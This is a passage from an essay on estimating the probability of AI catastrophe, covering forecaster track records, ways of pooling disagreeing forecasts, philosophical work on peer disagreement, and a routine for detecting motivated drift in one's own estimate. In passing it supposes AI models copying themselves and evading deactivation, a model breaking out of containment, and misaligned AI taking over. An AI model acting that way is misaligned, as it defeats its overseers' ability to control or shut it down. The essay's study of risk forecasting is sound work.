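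Superforecasters have changed their minds about AI progress since 2022. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, they expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. A reader may have good reason to adjust the tournament's 2.13% upward to account for the forecasters' low expectations of AI. But adjusting a 2026 figure in the same way would probably repeat a correction the forecasters have already made.

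The teacher would be making the opposite of her brother's mistake if she concluded from the experts' 60-fold overestimate of carbon capture that experts may exaggerate everything, including the danger from AI. The overestimate came from climate specialists, and expecting too much of a technology you like is different from expecting too much harm from one you fear.

### Skilled forecasters who disagree

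Following the best forecasters instead of comparing professions doesn't settle the question, because they disagree too. Samotsvety is a small forecasting group whose members have done very well in competitions. Thirteen of them gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, will take over by 2100. That is almost 12 times the 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe given by the tournament superforecasters.

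Part of the difference arises because the forecasters answered different questions. A takeover needn't kill a tenth of humanity, and Samotsvety's forecast assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before advanced AI existed. If the chance of such an earlier catastrophe is 10%, the 25% becomes 22.5%. If half of takeovers would also kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, as the December note assumes, the 22.5% becomes about 11%. That is still five times the superforecasters' figure and close to the AI experts' 12%. The wording would explain the whole difference only if fewer than one takeover in ten were that deadly.

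It's hard to say which group deserves more trust. 88 superforecasters took part in the tournament, which rewarded them for their forecasts and reasoning. Samotsvety's members may have known more about AI and spent longer on the question, but this is a guess. Thirteen people who choose to work together may also have come to share a view, like the brother's online group.

Even superforecasters answering the same question disagreed widely. Their median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, but individual answers in the first stage of the tournament ranged from zero to 21.9%. A reader therefore can't decide what to believe about extinction by relying on a forecaster's title alone.

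People can also easily find good forecasters who support their existing view. Scott Alexander singled out four forecasters or groups for especially strong results in his 2023 contest, and a reader of the tournament's results noticed that at least three of them were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. The same reader acknowledged that this was a tiny sample from overlapping communities and that their own estimates were also above average. A sceptic could assemble an equally impressive list from the tournament.

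### How much weight a record can justify

Waiting for a better record will not help much. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2030, the tournament's superforecasters will have given 99.99% to the correct answer and its AI experts 99.65%, a ratio of 1.003 to 1. If there is still no catastrophe by 2050, the ratio will be about 1.05 to 1. Another year without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence against the pessimists. A catastrophe by 2030 would favour the experts by 35 to 1, but that information would come too late to be of much use.

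Questions about AI progress can separate the groups better. In 2030, for example, the tournament will settle whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' view of progress by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1. In either case, the reader would still need the missing premise that links progress to risk.

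For now, the record supports using median forecasts rather than individual ones, and giving the public's estimates little weight. It also supports trusting the 2022 experts somewhat more than the 2022 superforecasters on how fast AI would improve, at odds of perhaps two or three to one. The newer panel gives no reason to keep favoring the experts in 2026, because its experts and superforecasters have made nearly the same forecasts and, so far, the same mistakes.

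The record alone justifies giving the experts and the superforecasters about equal weight on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. If the brother wants to give the experts three times as much weight, or the teacher wants to give the superforecasters that much more, they will have to justify it with what they know about AI.

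## Combining forecasts that disagree and deciding how far to move

If the experts and the superforecasters deserve about equal weight, their forecasts can be averaged, but the result depends on the kind of average. The tournament's median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The arithmetic mean of these is 1.7% and the geometric mean is 1.1%. A reader with her own estimate must then decide how far to move it towards the average, and philosophers have argued about that kind of decision for some twenty years.

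### Two midpoints and a range

The simplest way to pool two forecasts is to average the probabilities. The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, and then convert the result back into a probability. For extinction, the odds are about 0.0038 and 0.0309, so their geometric mean is 0.0109, which is a probability of 1.1%. This is halfway between the forecasts on the log-odds scale.

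| What to do with the two medians | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 0.38% to 3% | 2.13% to 12% |
| Average the probabilities | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Averaging the probabilities is right if one of the two groups is correct and you have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging with such a case, in which one expert says 1% and another says 10%. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.2%.

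The choice between averaging the probabilities and taking the geometric mean of the odds matters most when the forecasts are far apart. Suppose one engineer says a bridge has an even chance of collapsing under the next lorry, and another says the chance is one in a trillion. The average is about 25%. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in a million, which would make the bridge look safe despite the first engineer's warning. The average has the opposite weakness, because it hardly responds to how low the lower forecast is. If the superforecasters had put extinction at one in a million instead of 0.38%, the average would have fallen only from 1.7% to 1.5%.

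Pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds assumes that each is a noisy estimate of the same figure, with errors as likely to double the odds as to halve them. It also gives the same result whether a reader pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. If both groups see something ten times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't, the result is 9.8% in either order. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 14.7% if the reader pools first and 13.6% if they update first.

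The geometric mean of the odds scored better than the average in two large comparisons on questions that have since resolved. That is a good reason to use it for a crowd of individuals answering ordinary questions. The comparisons are weaker evidence for using it to combine two medians from groups with clashing assumptions on an unresolved question.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to tiny probabilities, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero. Questionnaires can easily produce tiny probabilities, as the experiment with "1 in X" answers showed. Combining the experts' 3% with the public's 1 in 30 million gives 0.003%, while combining it with the 2% the public gave when answering in percentages gives 2.5%.

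Someone can also keep the whole range instead of choosing a midpoint. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* covers "imprecise" methods, which keep a set of probabilities, as well as methods that produce one number. Keeping 2.13% to 12% assumes the least about who is right. But a range doesn't give a single expected loss, so a government deciding what to spend on precautions still needs one number. Almost any moderate estimate will also fall within the range.

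The range is better for checking a private estimate because it keeps the disagreement visible. A reader who needs one number should choose the rule before working out the result, to avoid picking whichever rule supports their existing view. Averaging gives a midpoint 1.6 times as high as the odds method for extinction and 1.4 times as high for catastrophe. These differences are far smaller than the gap between the groups.

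### A midpoint that nobody holds

Neither group's median is 5.2% or 7.1%, and there may be no sensible account of the future that leads to either number. If one friend thinks a restaurant is on the north side of town and another thinks it's on the south side, you won't find it by going to the centre. The 5.2% is close to the 5% that LEAP's experts gave in 2026, but this doesn't confirm the calculation, because their forecast came from different people four years later.

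New evidence should change the weight given to each forecaster as well as the forecasts themselves. Blake and Yael, two participants in the adversarial collaboration, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and 22.9%. Someone who trusts them equally and averages their forecasts gets about 11.6%. If METR finds that AI models can copy themselves and evade deactivation, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. Yael had also thought this finding about twice as likely as Blake did (31.5% against 15%), so the weight on Yael should rise from 50% to 68%, which brings the combined estimate to about 21%. If METR finds no such abilities by the deadline, the weight on Yael should fall to 45% and the combined estimate to about 9%.

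On the log-odds scale, the person in the middle therefore moves further than either Blake or Yael in both cases. She can work this out only if she remembers which two forecasts she combined to get 11.6% and what each forecaster expected to happen.

### Eighty-eight people who count as three

The tournament's catastrophe medians came from 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts, but that difference in size isn't enough reason to give the superforecasters nearly three times the weight. Weighting by group size would make sense if every forecaster were equally reliable and made independent errors. But forecasters read the same articles, learn the same methods and talk to one another, so they can make the same mistakes, and adding more forecasters doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

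Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, everyone's errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. Then n people are worth:

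effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 88 people with a correlation of 0.3, this is 88 / 27.1, or about 3.

| Correlation between errors | 30 AI experts (2022) | 88 superforecasters (2022) | 339 LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 88 | 339 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The effective number of forecasters can't exceed 1/ρ, however many people take part. At a correlation of 0.3, the superforecasters' advantage in numbers almost disappears, and even LEAP's much larger panel adds very little. The title of a later paper on Clemen and Winkler's result, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), is a good question to ask about any survey.

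Nobody knows the true correlation between people's errors in forecasting AI catastrophe, because measuring it requires knowing the right answer. The 0.3 is only an illustration. The correlation is unlikely to be near zero, though, because people who study AI risk share a great deal of information. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses experts whose opinions are linked for this reason. The formula also describes the average of many estimates, and a median behaves similarly but not identically.

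The formula also shows why it helps to consult a different kind of forecaster. At a correlation of 0.3, recruiting another 88 superforecasters would raise their effective number from 3.25 to 3.29. Adding the 30 AI experts instead would raise it to 6.3 if the experts' errors were unrelated to the superforecasters'. The two groups surely share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller, but it is still a good reason to keep looking at both even after forming a view about which is better.

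### An adviser as good as yourself

The December note put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 15%, and LEAP's median expert put it at 5%. How far the note's estimate should move depends partly on how good the experts are and partly on how to use an expert's opinion after judging how good that expert is.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates these two problems and addresses only the second. He calls rating advisers "a huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter" and offers no substantive answer. A peer, in his sense, is someone you would have thought, before either of you looked into the subject, as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed. On Elga's equal weight view, when you and a peer do disagree, you should still think her as likely to be right as you are.

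In Elga's main argument, you and a friend judge the winners of many close horse races, and you start out believing that you are equally good at it. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right whenever you disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, you would believe that you had been right in about 70 of them and conclude that you were clearly the better judge, though nobody had checked any of the results. Elga considers this absurd, and he seems right. Any rule that lets people favour their own judgement just because it is theirs allows them to build up an imaginary track record in this way.

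You can give a friend's judgment equal weight and still reject an answer that looks insane. If you calculate that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner and your friend says $280, you may trust your own answer, because before doing the sum you would have agreed that an answer one of you finds insane is probably wrong. But if your friend finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has been right in about half of such disputes, the odds are even again.

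The dispute about AI looks like this last case, since each camp in the adversarial collaboration thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Anyone who dismisses the other side's estimate as absurd has to take into account that the other side reacts the same way.

Elga argues that we can accept the equal weight view without giving up our opinions on everything controversial. Clever and well-informed friends disagree with us about nearly all of it, but he says we seldom count such friends as peers. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even before considering abortion she expects Beth to get it wrong, and the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to move toward Beth's opinion.

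This keeps the view from being absurd but makes it much less useful as a check. Opinions about AI risk cluster in the same way. People who disagree about catastrophe often disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether it will seek power and whether companies can be trusted. The teacher's brother could go through that list, conclude that sceptics are wrong about all of it, and count only his online group as peers. Elga himself observes that the people we count as peers on controversial questions tend to agree with us, so a reader who selects her peers this way will mostly hear her own opinion again.

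### Rating the experts without using your conclusion

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two forecasters who trained together, study the same weather data and have equally good records. One gives rain a 55% chance and the other gives it 45%. Christensen thinks each should move towards the other unless there is a special reason to expect one of them to do better this time.

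He also argues against the tolerant attitude, common with p(doom), that each person can have a view and leave others to theirs. In his example, two doctors have the same information about a dying patient. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is only 35% confident. The first doctor can't reasonably order the treatment while saying that her colleague's opinion is as well supported as her own. She has to either believe that her colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move her own estimate.

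In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen sets out a principle called Independence. When you assess how good someone's opinion is to decide whether to change yours, you should do it in a way that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind" your original belief. If you put the risk at 15%, Independence rules out dismissing someone who says 5% on the grounds that they must have underestimated it. A beginner could use that argument to dismiss any number of experts on any subject.

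Independence is the most useful idea in this literature for a person worried about motivated drift. Christensen describes a volunteer in a drug trial who may have taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. Recordings of earlier trials show him heatedly defending answers that were plainly wrong. If he takes a pill and then solves a problem, he should doubt his answer even if every step looks right to him, and rereading the steps won't help much. Wishes and fears can have a similar effect. If they have distorted someone's reasoning about AI, and that person uses the same reasoning to rate the experts, the ratings will be distorted too.

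Under this principle, the December note's author can give less weight to LEAP's experts because many are economists or policy researchers with no special knowledge of how AI systems work. She can also consider how the institute chose them, how long they spent on the question, and how accurate their AI forecasts have been so far. She can't discount them for failing to see how dangerous AI is, because that is what she and they disagree about.

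Christensen adds that moving towards someone isn't always the right response, even to a peer. Suppose you are 92% sure of something, having lowered your confidence a little because you sometimes make mistakes, and your friend independently reached 91% in much the same way. Her answer, though slightly lower, suggests that you didn't make a mistake, so you should probably end up above 92%, which averaging the two answers can't produce. This reasoning depends on the two of you having reached your answers separately, and shared reading makes that doubtful for AI forecasts.

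### The evidence still counts

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues that on the equal weight view, the original evidence stops mattering once peers have compared estimates. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which strongly supports a probability of 20%. One judges it correctly and says 20%, and the other misjudges it and says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but the peers say 70% and 90%. Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes it reasonable for them to split the difference and believe 80%.

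On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, people should weigh both the original evidence and the fact that others read it differently, even if they have reasoned well themselves. In his example, a mathematician finds a correct proof, but one colleague after another examines it independently and declares it unsound. She should become less confident, although she is right. The more colleagues reject the proof, the more weight their opinion should get, until in extreme cases it outweighs everything else.

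Christensen replies that splitting the difference was meant only as the correct response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. It doesn't fix earlier mistakes, and a person who has misread the original evidence still has other reasons to change her mind. This defence seems fair, but it means that moving towards the experts can't turn a careless 15% into a well-founded estimate. If the author and the experts have both put the danger too high, or both too low, any number between theirs will be wrong in the same direction.

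The two sides would probably give most readers similar advice about p(doom). Kelly lets people resist disagreement when they have strong evidence, such as a proof, and have read it correctly. The arguments about AI catastrophe are much weaker than a proof. Teshi multiplied reasonable-looking inputs in two ways and got risks of 0.16% and 27%, so someone whose 15% rests on a calculation like that has little evidence that could outweigh a panel's. But the swamping effect needs many independent opinions, and a panel of 339 people might provide the equivalent of three, so she has a strong reason to move her estimate but not to discard everything she knows.

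### Giving up your own vote

Some people go further and argue for a strong form of epistemic modesty, in which a person should give their own opinion no more weight than any one peer's, and less than that of someone who knows the subject better. On this view, the estimate in the December note should move to roughly the experts' 5%.

Suppose a stranger sees two estimates, 15% and 5%, and knows only that the two forecasters are equally reliable. He will choose a number in between, because favouring either estimate would increase his expected error. One of the forecasters, deciding whether to revise her own estimate, knows more than the stranger. But if what she knows about herself and the other forecaster is also evenly balanced, she has the same reason to choose a number in between, since an estimate isn't more accurate because it is hers.

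Her reasons, some of which are good, are already part of the 15%, so combining the two estimates doesn't ignore them, though she may feel that it does. If she then goes over her arguments again and moves the combined estimate back up, she counts them twice.

The average of 100 independent guesses typically has a tenth of the error of a single guess. If the guesses have a correlation of 0.3, the average has about 55% of the error of one guess. That is still a much larger improvement than most people can get by thinking a little harder.

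There are several objections.

- **Someone still has to choose the experts.** In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that no bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project knew better. A person who wanted to defer had to know that the question belonged to physics. For AI, the candidates include researchers who build the systems, people who study the dangers and people who are good at forecasting, and no expertise in AI is needed to see that their answers differ severalfold. Choosing among them takes some of the same judgement that modesty asks the reader to set aside.
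- **A bad argument can be a good reason to trust someone less.** If a doctor recommends a sleeping pill and then explains that it works by homeopathy, it would be strange to go on treating her as reliable about that pill. Yet a strict version of Independence seems to require it, because her argument is about the disputed question itself. Defenders can answer that people who allow themselves this exception will use it whenever they dislike a conclusion.
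- **The view tells its supporters to doubt it.** Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so a person who accepts it has to become less confident in it when she learns that her peers reject it. Many do. *More hope for conciliationism*, which defends views of this kind, acknowledges that they have received "largely negative attention".
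- **If everyone deferred, nobody would find anything out.** Someone has to examine the arguments for there to be an expert opinion worth adopting.

The objection about choosing experts is the most serious one here, and it has no general solution. Looking at both groups reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The exception for bad arguments is reasonable if the reader applies it evenly. For example, she might discount an expert who says that an AI could simply be unplugged, provided she would also discount an equally weak argument on her own side. She can judge this much more easily from a written explanation than from a median, which comes with no argument to examine. Weatherson's objection is a serious problem for the theory, but a reader can judge that ignoring 300 experts is unwise without settling how the theory applies to itself.

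Modest people have a sensible answer to the last objection: they can keep two estimates. A person should tell others the estimate she reached by studying the arguments herself, and act on the one she reached after taking other people's opinions into account.

A survey can be distorted when people report estimates they have already adjusted towards someone else's. Suppose three colleagues would say 20%, 2% and 2% if each answered alone, which averages 8%. The first announces 20%. The second moves halfway towards it before answering, and says 11%. The third answers alone and says 2%. The average is now 11%, because the first colleague's opinion has in effect been counted one and a half times. Experts who have read earlier expert surveys could easily adjust their answers in the same way without meaning to.

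### From 15% to somewhere lower

The table shows what the author's 15% would become at each degree of deference to the experts' 5%. It adjusts the estimate on the log-odds scale, where the two figures are 1.21 apart.

| Weight on the experts | New estimate for catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| A quarter | 11.5% |
| Half | 8.8% |
| Three quarters | 6.6% |
| All | 5% |

For a half weight, her log-odds go from −1.73 to −2.34, midway to the experts' −2.94. Averaging the percentages would give 10% instead.

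Giving the panel half the weight treats it as one person whose judgement is exactly as good as hers. If the panel is equivalent to about 3.3 independent people, each as reliable as she is, and her errors are independent of theirs, she should give it 3.3 / 4.3 of the weight, or 77%. If her errors resemble theirs because she has read the same things, her own share should be even smaller. Giving the panel a quarter of the weight implies that she trusts her own judgement three times as much as the panel's. To justify that, she would need a reason that satisfies Independence, such as years of work on the subject or a record of better forecasts.

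For someone without one, giving the panel's forecast a weight between a half and three quarters seems right, which puts the estimate between 6.6% and 8.8%. Moving all the way to 5% would assume that the panellists share no blind spot that she lacks. There is no way to tell from the outside whether that is true, and the institute may have left out people who would have agreed with her.

Which group she moves towards matters about as much as how far she moves. Moving halfway from 15% towards the tournament's superforecasters would take her to 5.8%, and moving halfway towards its AI experts would take her to 13.4%. Both are lower than 15%, so she should lower her estimate whichever group she trusts. A reader who starts at 5% would drop to 3.3% or rise to 7.8% by the same procedure, and she can't tell from the published forecasts which direction is right.

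News the panel hasn't seen is a legitimate reason to adjust its figure. Elga gives the example of a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5% without knowing that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. Copying her 5% would be a mistake, but you can still use her judgement by asking what she would say if she knew. LEAP's experts answered before the Hugging Face breach in July. Suppose the author thinks that all the important news since June, taken together and including the reassuring news, is 1.3 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The experts' 5% becomes 6.4%, and giving that figure half the weight moves her estimate to 9.9% instead of 8.8%. Her own 15% needs no adjustment, because she wrote it in December and had already heard the news.

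The other lines in her note have to change as well. She had assumed that half of AI takeovers would be catastrophes and a fifth would cause extinction. If she keeps those fractions, a catastrophe estimate of 8.8% lowers her takeover estimate from 30% to 17.6% and her extinction estimate from 6% to 3.5%. Or she might keep the 30% for takeover and decide that the experts are right about how deadly a takeover would be. The panel's median doesn't show which of her assumptions its members would dispute, so she has to choose which one to change and write down her choice.

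People who don't decide in advance how far to move will probably move too little. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, showed them someone else's answers and let them revise. The participants stayed closer to their own first answers than to the advice, although weighting the two equally would have made them more accurate. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest this is because people know the reasons for their own opinion but can't see an adviser's. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, so a reader who remembers one expert's embarrassing forecast may discount a whole panel because of it.

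These experiments used questions with known answers, so they can't show what weight is best for a forecast about 2100. But the explanation applies more strongly to p(doom), where a person may have spent months collecting reasons and sees only a single number from the other side. The simplest remedy is to choose the weight before looking up the forecast. The author could add to her note that she will give the median expert on the next large panel a weight of one half, whatever the median turns out to be. If she later wants to change that weight, she can ask whether she would have wanted to if the experts had said 40%.

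## Checking changes in the estimate for motivated drift

The writer of the December note protects her first comparison with the panel by choosing a weight in advance. Her estimate will keep changing after that, and she can also decide in advance how to examine the changes. The routine below is put together from the evidence so far, such as the finding that people anchored less when they expected to justify their judgements. Nobody has tested it as a treatment for motivated drift.

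1. Choose one or two anchors. Write down the exact question, who answers it, and how much weight their answer will get.
2. Write down your private estimate and convert it to log-odds. Subtract the anchor's log-odds to get the gap. For 15% against the panel's 5%, the gap is 1.21.
3. Set a date for looking again. Once a year is enough for an event with a deadline of 2100.
4. On that date, answer the old question again before looking up the anchor or rereading your old reasons. Also write down what you expect the anchor to be now.
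5. Look up the anchor and work out the new gap. The new gap minus the old one is the divergence.
6. If the divergence is more than about 0.7 in either direction, explain it in writing and give each reason a size.

Fixed dates for reviewing an estimate matter because people otherwise review it when something has just frightened or comforted them. Axios reported an online panic in the week of Coxon's resignation, and any estimate revised that week partly reflected that panic.

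The prediction in step 4 is an easy test of honesty. If the author's estimate has dropped a long way and she expects the panel's to be unchanged, she already suspects that her reasons wouldn't persuade the panel.

The threshold of 0.7, which is a doubling or halving of the odds relative to the anchor, is a judgement. Rewording a question doubled the AI researchers' median, and people's answers vary even when the wording stays the same. A reader can measure how much her own answers vary by answering twice, a week apart, without looking at her first answer. If the two answers differ by 0.9, a threshold of 0.7 is too strict for her.

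### From 15% to 4% in a year

Suppose that in December 2027 the author answers her old question and gets 4% for a catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute has meanwhile asked the same LEAP experts again, and their median has gone from 5% to 6%. (Both of the new figures are invented.)

| | December 2026 | December 2027 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimate | 15% | 4% | −1.44 |
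| Panel's median | 5% | 6% | +0.19 |
| Gap between them, in log-odds | +1.21 | −0.43 | −1.64 |

A level check tests whether an estimate is within the published range. If that range runs from the tournament superforecasters' 2.13% to the AI experts' 12%, her estimate moved into it over the year by falling from 15% to 4%. By this check alone, the change was an improvement.

A change check asks whether the estimate moved when the anchor didn't. The panel became slightly more worried while she became much less so. Relative to the panel's odds, hers fell to about a fifth of what they had been, and she owes herself an explanation. It might look like this:

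| Reason | Effect on her log-odds |
|---|---|
| News that also reached the panel | +0.19 |
| She now thinks a quarter of takeovers would kill more than a tenth of humanity, not half | −0.78 |
| A year passed without a catastrophe | −0.02 |
| No reason she can name | −0.83 |
| Total | −1.44 |

For the first entry, she assumes the year's public news should have changed her estimate as much as it changed the experts' estimates. The second entry is a change she made to one of the fractions in her note after reading an argument that an AI in control would have little reason to kill most people. She may be right, though the panellists could have read the same argument.

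The third entry is tiny because she expected little of the risk to fall in one year. If she assigned 0.3 percentage points of her 15% to 2027, a year without a catastrophe lowers her estimate to 14.7%. The estimates from the AI models behind the AIRO dashboard would have changed even less. In September 2026, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

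The reasons she can name lower her estimate from 15% to just under 9%. To lower it further to 4%, she would need evidence that the panel has overlooked and that is 2.3 times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe as in one that doesn't. Unless she can say what that evidence is, she should record 9% as her estimate.

Even a complete list of reasons wouldn't rule out motivated drift. The people in Kunda's experiments built their cases from real memories, and she could likewise fill a page with true reasons that all support the conclusion she wants. For each reason, she should ask whether an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion would have changed her estimate as much. She should also list what else changed in her life that year, such as a pregnancy, a new job at an AI company or a new circle of friends. She doesn't put a number on any of these changes, but uses them to decide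 which of her reasons to reread most suspiciously.

### From 3% to 10% in the same year

A colleague of hers wrote down 3% in December 2026, spent much of the year watching videos about AI risk, and now estimates 10%. His log-odds rose by 1.28 and the panel's rose by 0.19, so his divergence is +1.09, which means his odds have roughly tripled relative to the panel's. Both of his estimates pass the level check.

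His change is easier to defend than hers because the arguments in the videos were new to him. The experts had known those arguments for years, so he could have learned something real from them even though they gave the panel no reason to change its estimate. The panel's unchanged estimate therefore doesn't count against his change.

But catching up should usually bring him closer to the people who already know the arguments. His move from 3% to 6% did that, and it raised his log-odds by 0.72. His move from 6% to 10% took him past them and added another 0.55. This second move is the suspicious one, unless he knows why the experts underrate the arguments he found so convincing.

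The fall in her estimate divides in the same way. Going from 15% to the panel's 6% is a drop of 1.02 in log-odds towards the experts, and going from there to 4% is a drop of 0.43 away from them. This division is crude, since a person could also learn something that only half the panel knows, but it treats falling and rising estimates the same way.

### One evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments that colleagues had suggested. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

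For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The medians make the evening look more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only stay the same or jump to another range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down. In log-odds, the midpoint of the median range rose by 0.85, but the mean rose by only 0.26.

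| What they had heard about the subject before | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level", by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience's estimate was far from the surveyed AI researchers' before anyone spoke, and further away afterward. Measured from the middle of the median range, the gap to the researchers' 5% grew from 2.94 to 3.79 in log-odds. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, while the researchers weren't told to assume this. But the audience answered the same question twice, so the wording can't explain the change between the two answers. More generally, when checking changes in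 an estimate, a difference in wording that affects both dates equally mostly cancels out.

The share of people who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had heard only a little before. Those who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which is partly why Kestin and Soares think people were updating their beliefs. This is weak evidence, because a good speaker with a bad argument would also leave people surer of what they had just come to believe.

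Everyone gave about the same estimates at the start, whatever they had heard before, and by the end of the evening the people who knew less gave higher estimates than the people who knew more. This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that newcomers were learning what better-informed people already knew, either, because the newcomers should then have started at a different level and moved towards the better-informed people. The comparison is shaky for the self-described experts, because there were only ten of them and two changed their answer.

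This doesn't show that the newcomers were wrong to raise their estimates, or that fear made them do it. An hour of argument is evidence for someone who has never heard it. But Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, some people may have felt pressure to give the answer he had argued for, and there was no second evening with a sceptical speaker for comparison. If a sceptic had moved the newcomers 12 points down, we would know that they were following whichever speaker they heard. Kestin and Soares also report no later poll, so the rise may have faded within a week.

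Participants in the adversarial collaboration moved much less in eight weeks, but they had heard most of the arguments before. At Harvard too, three-quarters of the people who had heard a great deal didn't change their minds. A jump of more than 1 in log-odds is therefore stranger in someone who has followed the subject for years than in a beginner. A beginner who has just been to a talk should still wait for her fixed date before revising her estimate.

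### How much should an honest estimate move?

A person without any wishes or fears about AI would still change her estimate as evidence came in, but she couldn't expect it to rise or fall on average. If she is at 15% and expects on average to be at 10% next year, she should be at 10% today. This principle, called conservation of expected evidence, has consequences that help in judging a change.

One check is the limit on large rises, which also applied to the sceptics' very low estimates. An honest forecaster who starts at 15% has at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 45%, and one who starts at 3% has at most a 30% chance of ever reaching 10%.

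The limit on falls is much looser. From 15%, the chance of ever falling to 4% can be as high as 89%. If no catastrophe is coming, an unbiased estimate has to reach zero eventually, and someone at 15% thinks there will probably be no catastrophe. We should therefore expect most unbiased people who start at 15% to become less worried in the long run. A fall by itself is weak evidence of wishful thinking, and a rise like the colleague's is a little more surprising but far from proof of bias.

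She can also compare the size of a change with what she should have expected. Her estimate will finish at either 0 or 100%, and for an unbiased forecaster the squares of all the changes add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the starting estimate. At 15% that is 0.1275. A one-point change adds 0.0001 to this total, so if every change were that small, she should expect about 1,275 of them on average. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* states the practical conclusion in its title. Someone whose estimate hasn't changed at all in five years may have stopped paying attention.

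Her fall of 11 points, squared, is 0.0121, nearly a tenth of the total. If she expects the evidence to arrive evenly until 2100, a typical year's change is about 4 points, so a fall of 11 points is unusually large. If she expects the next ten years to settle the question, a typical year's change is 11 points and hers is ordinary. She can use this comparison only if she wrote down in 2026 when she expected the evidence to arrive.

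A commenter under the same post gives an example with very uneven steps. Someone puts doom at 50%, spread evenly over the next ten years, with no risk after that. Each week without doom lowers the estimate by about a tenth of a point, and the only large change comes if doom arrives. As long as it doesn't, the estimate should fall steadily for years, reaching 33% at the halfway point.

So a long run of updates in one direction doesn't prove bias. Some people tell anyone whose worry about AI keeps slowly rising to notice the trend and "just update all the way". *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* resists that advice, and I think the example above shows why it can be wrong.

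The person who has come down to 33% has no reason to jump to zero, because half of the dangerous decade is still ahead.

Feelings can also lag behind beliefs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls having the concepts of AI risk for a long time without being "viscerally worried", and meeting many others in the field whose "head was convinced, but not their gut". Suppose someone like that reads about a model breaking out of containment and the danger suddenly feels real. Her estimate may jump. A friend would attribute the jump to fear, while she might say her gut has caught up with an argument she accepted years ago. But if her written estimate already came from that argument, it shouldn't change just because her feelings have. The reverse happens when a danger that once felt vivid becomes familiar and her estimate falls as the worry fades. In both cases it helps to write down whether the estimate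 came from working through the reasons or from asking how worried she felt.

### What the disagreement between experts and superforecasters costs

The level check is much less useful for detecting drift. The range from 2.13% to 12% spans 1.84 in log-odds, so a person who starts near the bottom can multiply her odds by six and stay inside it. The range for extinction, from 0.38% to 3%, is wider still, at 2.09. The check can flag an estimate of 60%, but a drift as large as the author's could easily fit inside the range.

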